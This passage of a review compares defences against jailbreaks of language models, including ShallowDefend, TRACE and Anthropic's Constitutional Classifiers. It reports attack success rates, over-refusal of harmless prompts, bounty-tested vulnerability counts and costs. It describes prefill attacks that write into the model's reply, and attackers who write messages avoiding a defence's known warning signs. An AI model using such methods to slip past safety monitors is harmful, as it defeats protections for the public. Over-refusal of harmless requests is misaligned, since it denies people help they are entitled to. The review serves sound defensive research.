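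Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB. The paper describes this as "somewhat higher over-refusal", which understates the increase, since the rate more than tripled on Qwen. Some competing methods also refused many harmless prompts. X-Boundary, which works on a model's activations, had an average ASR of 13.7% on Llama, compared with 9.6% for ShallowDefend, and refused 50.3% of the prompts in XSB.

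Most of the protection seems to come from the decision line. When the researchers removed it and kept the assessment of the user's intent, the trained model resisted the human attacks even less than the original Llama did. They also replaced the model's assessment and decision with their own. Forcing a decision to refuse made even an untrained model's replies safe. Forcing a decision to comply made untrained models much less safe, but trained models still often held back, so the training had also changed how they wrote the reply.

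ShallowDefend assumes that the attacker controls only the user's messages. To see what happens when that assumption fails, the researchers forced a decision to refuse, inserted the first tokens of a real harmful answer after it, and let the model continue. In untrained models, a few tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama resisted short insertions well and weakened gradually as they grew longer. The trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained one, and the difference disappeared with longer insertions. The researchers conclude that the protection fails when an attacker can write far enough into the assistant's reply. A service that uses this method therefore still has to reject prefills or add a defence that works partway through an answer.

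### Constitutional Classifiers

THRD, ShallowDefend and TRACE are research projects on small open models. Anthropic has developed a system called Constitutional Classifiers for its commercial models. The system is narrower in aim, since the published versions focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the original design. A "constitution" sets out which content is harmful and which is allowed. Language models use it to generate many training examples, so the company can change the rules and retrain the classifiers without collecting new data by hand. One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the model's output as it appears and can stop it partway through. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

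The output classifier had no access to the input. An answer can be meaningless or innocent by itself but harmful as a reply to a particular question, so this design could miss some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which assesses the output together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the prompt first, then checks again as the model writes.

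Reading more text with a larger classifier costs more, so they divided the work. In the final system, a linear probe reads the activations that Claude has already computed while writing its answer, which makes the extra cost almost zero. The probe watches every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

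final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The probe's alarm only triggers a second check, so developers can make the probe sensitive without refusing many harmless requests. The probe and the second check also tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, they worked better together than either did alone.

Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that would work across eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the protected model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

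| System | Computing cost, original design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in overhead. If the rebuilt version of the original design had the same 23% overhead as the 2025 system, the final system's overhead would be less than 1%.

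The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust, with one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The exchange classifier's rate would give about 1.8 in that many attempts, so finding one is almost no evidence about which is better. The evidence that reading the whole exchange helps is somewhat stronger. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the original design. But the systems protected different Claude models, and some tests used different questions and rewards.

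In about 1,736 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions in the required detail. The two-classifier system had also passed that test, but experts outside the reward programme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools, and the same could happen to its successor. These totals also combine every kind of jailbreak, so they don't show how well the system handles gradual escalation.

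The final system refused about 0.05% of requests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall came before the new design. The rate includes any real attacks in the traffic, so the share of harmless requests refused must be slightly lower. That share could be far higher for people who work in chemistry or biology, because the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

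OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its first stage checks for a sensitive topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for an attempted jailbreak.

### Privacy, cost and harmless conversations

A monitor can check a whole conversation without storing anything new, because the service already has to process the whole conversation to write the next reply. Linking separate conversations is more intrusive. The company has to keep them, work out which belong to the same person, and search them for a common purpose, and an attacker can still open a second account. Storing only a risk score for each conversation would be less intrusive, but Li and colleagues argue that the link has to preserve the partial goals and the intermediate answers. A risk score doesn't contain those details, so a reviewer couldn't use it to recognise the combined goal. A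 company could limit the intrusion by linking records only for the most dangerous subjects, though it would then miss goals split across conversations on other subjects.

Delay and extra computation are weaker objections than they were. THRD's delay of 15 seconds or more would be unacceptable in most chat products, and TRACE generates about 250 extra tokens before answering an ordinary message. But Anthropic's figures show that a company can check every exchange with very little extra computation if most of the checking reuses calculations the model has already made. This requires access to the model's activations, so a business that builds on someone else's API cannot do it.

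Harmless conversations on sensitive subjects are a more serious problem, because they can look like attacks. A nurse, or a novelist researching a poisoning, might ask about overdoses, then which drugs are hardest to detect, then how long they stay in the blood. The best reply to this objection is that reading the whole conversation gives a defence more evidence of harmless intent as well as harmful intent. For example, the nurse may have mentioned a patient ten messages earlier. TRACE's requirement to argue for both readings is meant to use such evidence, and its results on harmless prompts suggest that a defence can be strict without refusing many more of them.

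But XSTest, XSB and PHTest all consist of single prompts. They test whether a defence overreacts to one alarming word or topic, not to a series of them. TRACE raised almost no alarms in ordinary multi-turn conversations, but these are easy cases, and the detector that Sheta and colleagues tested did far worse on real conversations than on artificial ones. To measure such overreaction properly, developers need long, innocent conversations about drugs, weapons, abuse and crime. Miah and colleagues' method could produce them. They wrote up to three earlier exchanges leading towards each sensitive but harmless question, but used the results for training, not testing.

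The low attack success rates also come from tests in which the attackers did not know how the defence worked. The ShallowDefend study used fixed attack scripts, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The attacks used against THRD and TRACE reacted to the model's replies, which made the test harder, but they were not designed to defeat either system. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks written with THRD's prompts and scoring in mind could do better. Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew TRACE's list of 11 signs could write messages that avoid them, or try to manipulate the written assessment itself. Anthropic's tests come closest to measuring how a defence holds up against attackers who adapt to it, because the testers had a financial incentive and could spend weeks learning how the system behaved. Experts still broke the two-classifier system, which the paid testers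 had failed to do.
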